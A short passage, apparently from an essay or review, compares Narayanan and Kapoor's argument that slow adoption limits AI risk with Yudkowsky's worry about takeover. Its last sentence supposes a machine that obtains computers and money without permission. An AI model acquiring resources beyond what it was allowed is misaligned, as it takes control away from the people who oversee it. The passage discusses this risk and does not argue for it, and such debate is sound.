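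Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the comparison with apes. Modern people's knowledge and tools would make them seem superintelligent to their distant ancestors, who had nearly the same bodies and brains. If people can keep adding AI to those tools, a more capable machine need not leave them behind as humans left chimpanzees behind.

Slow adoption is reassuring only while people control the machines they use. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this and give much of their attention to keeping that control. Slow adoption limits a machine that has to wait for managers and regulators to approve it, but it would do much less to limit one that could obtain computers and money without permission, the kind that mainly worries Yudkowsky.
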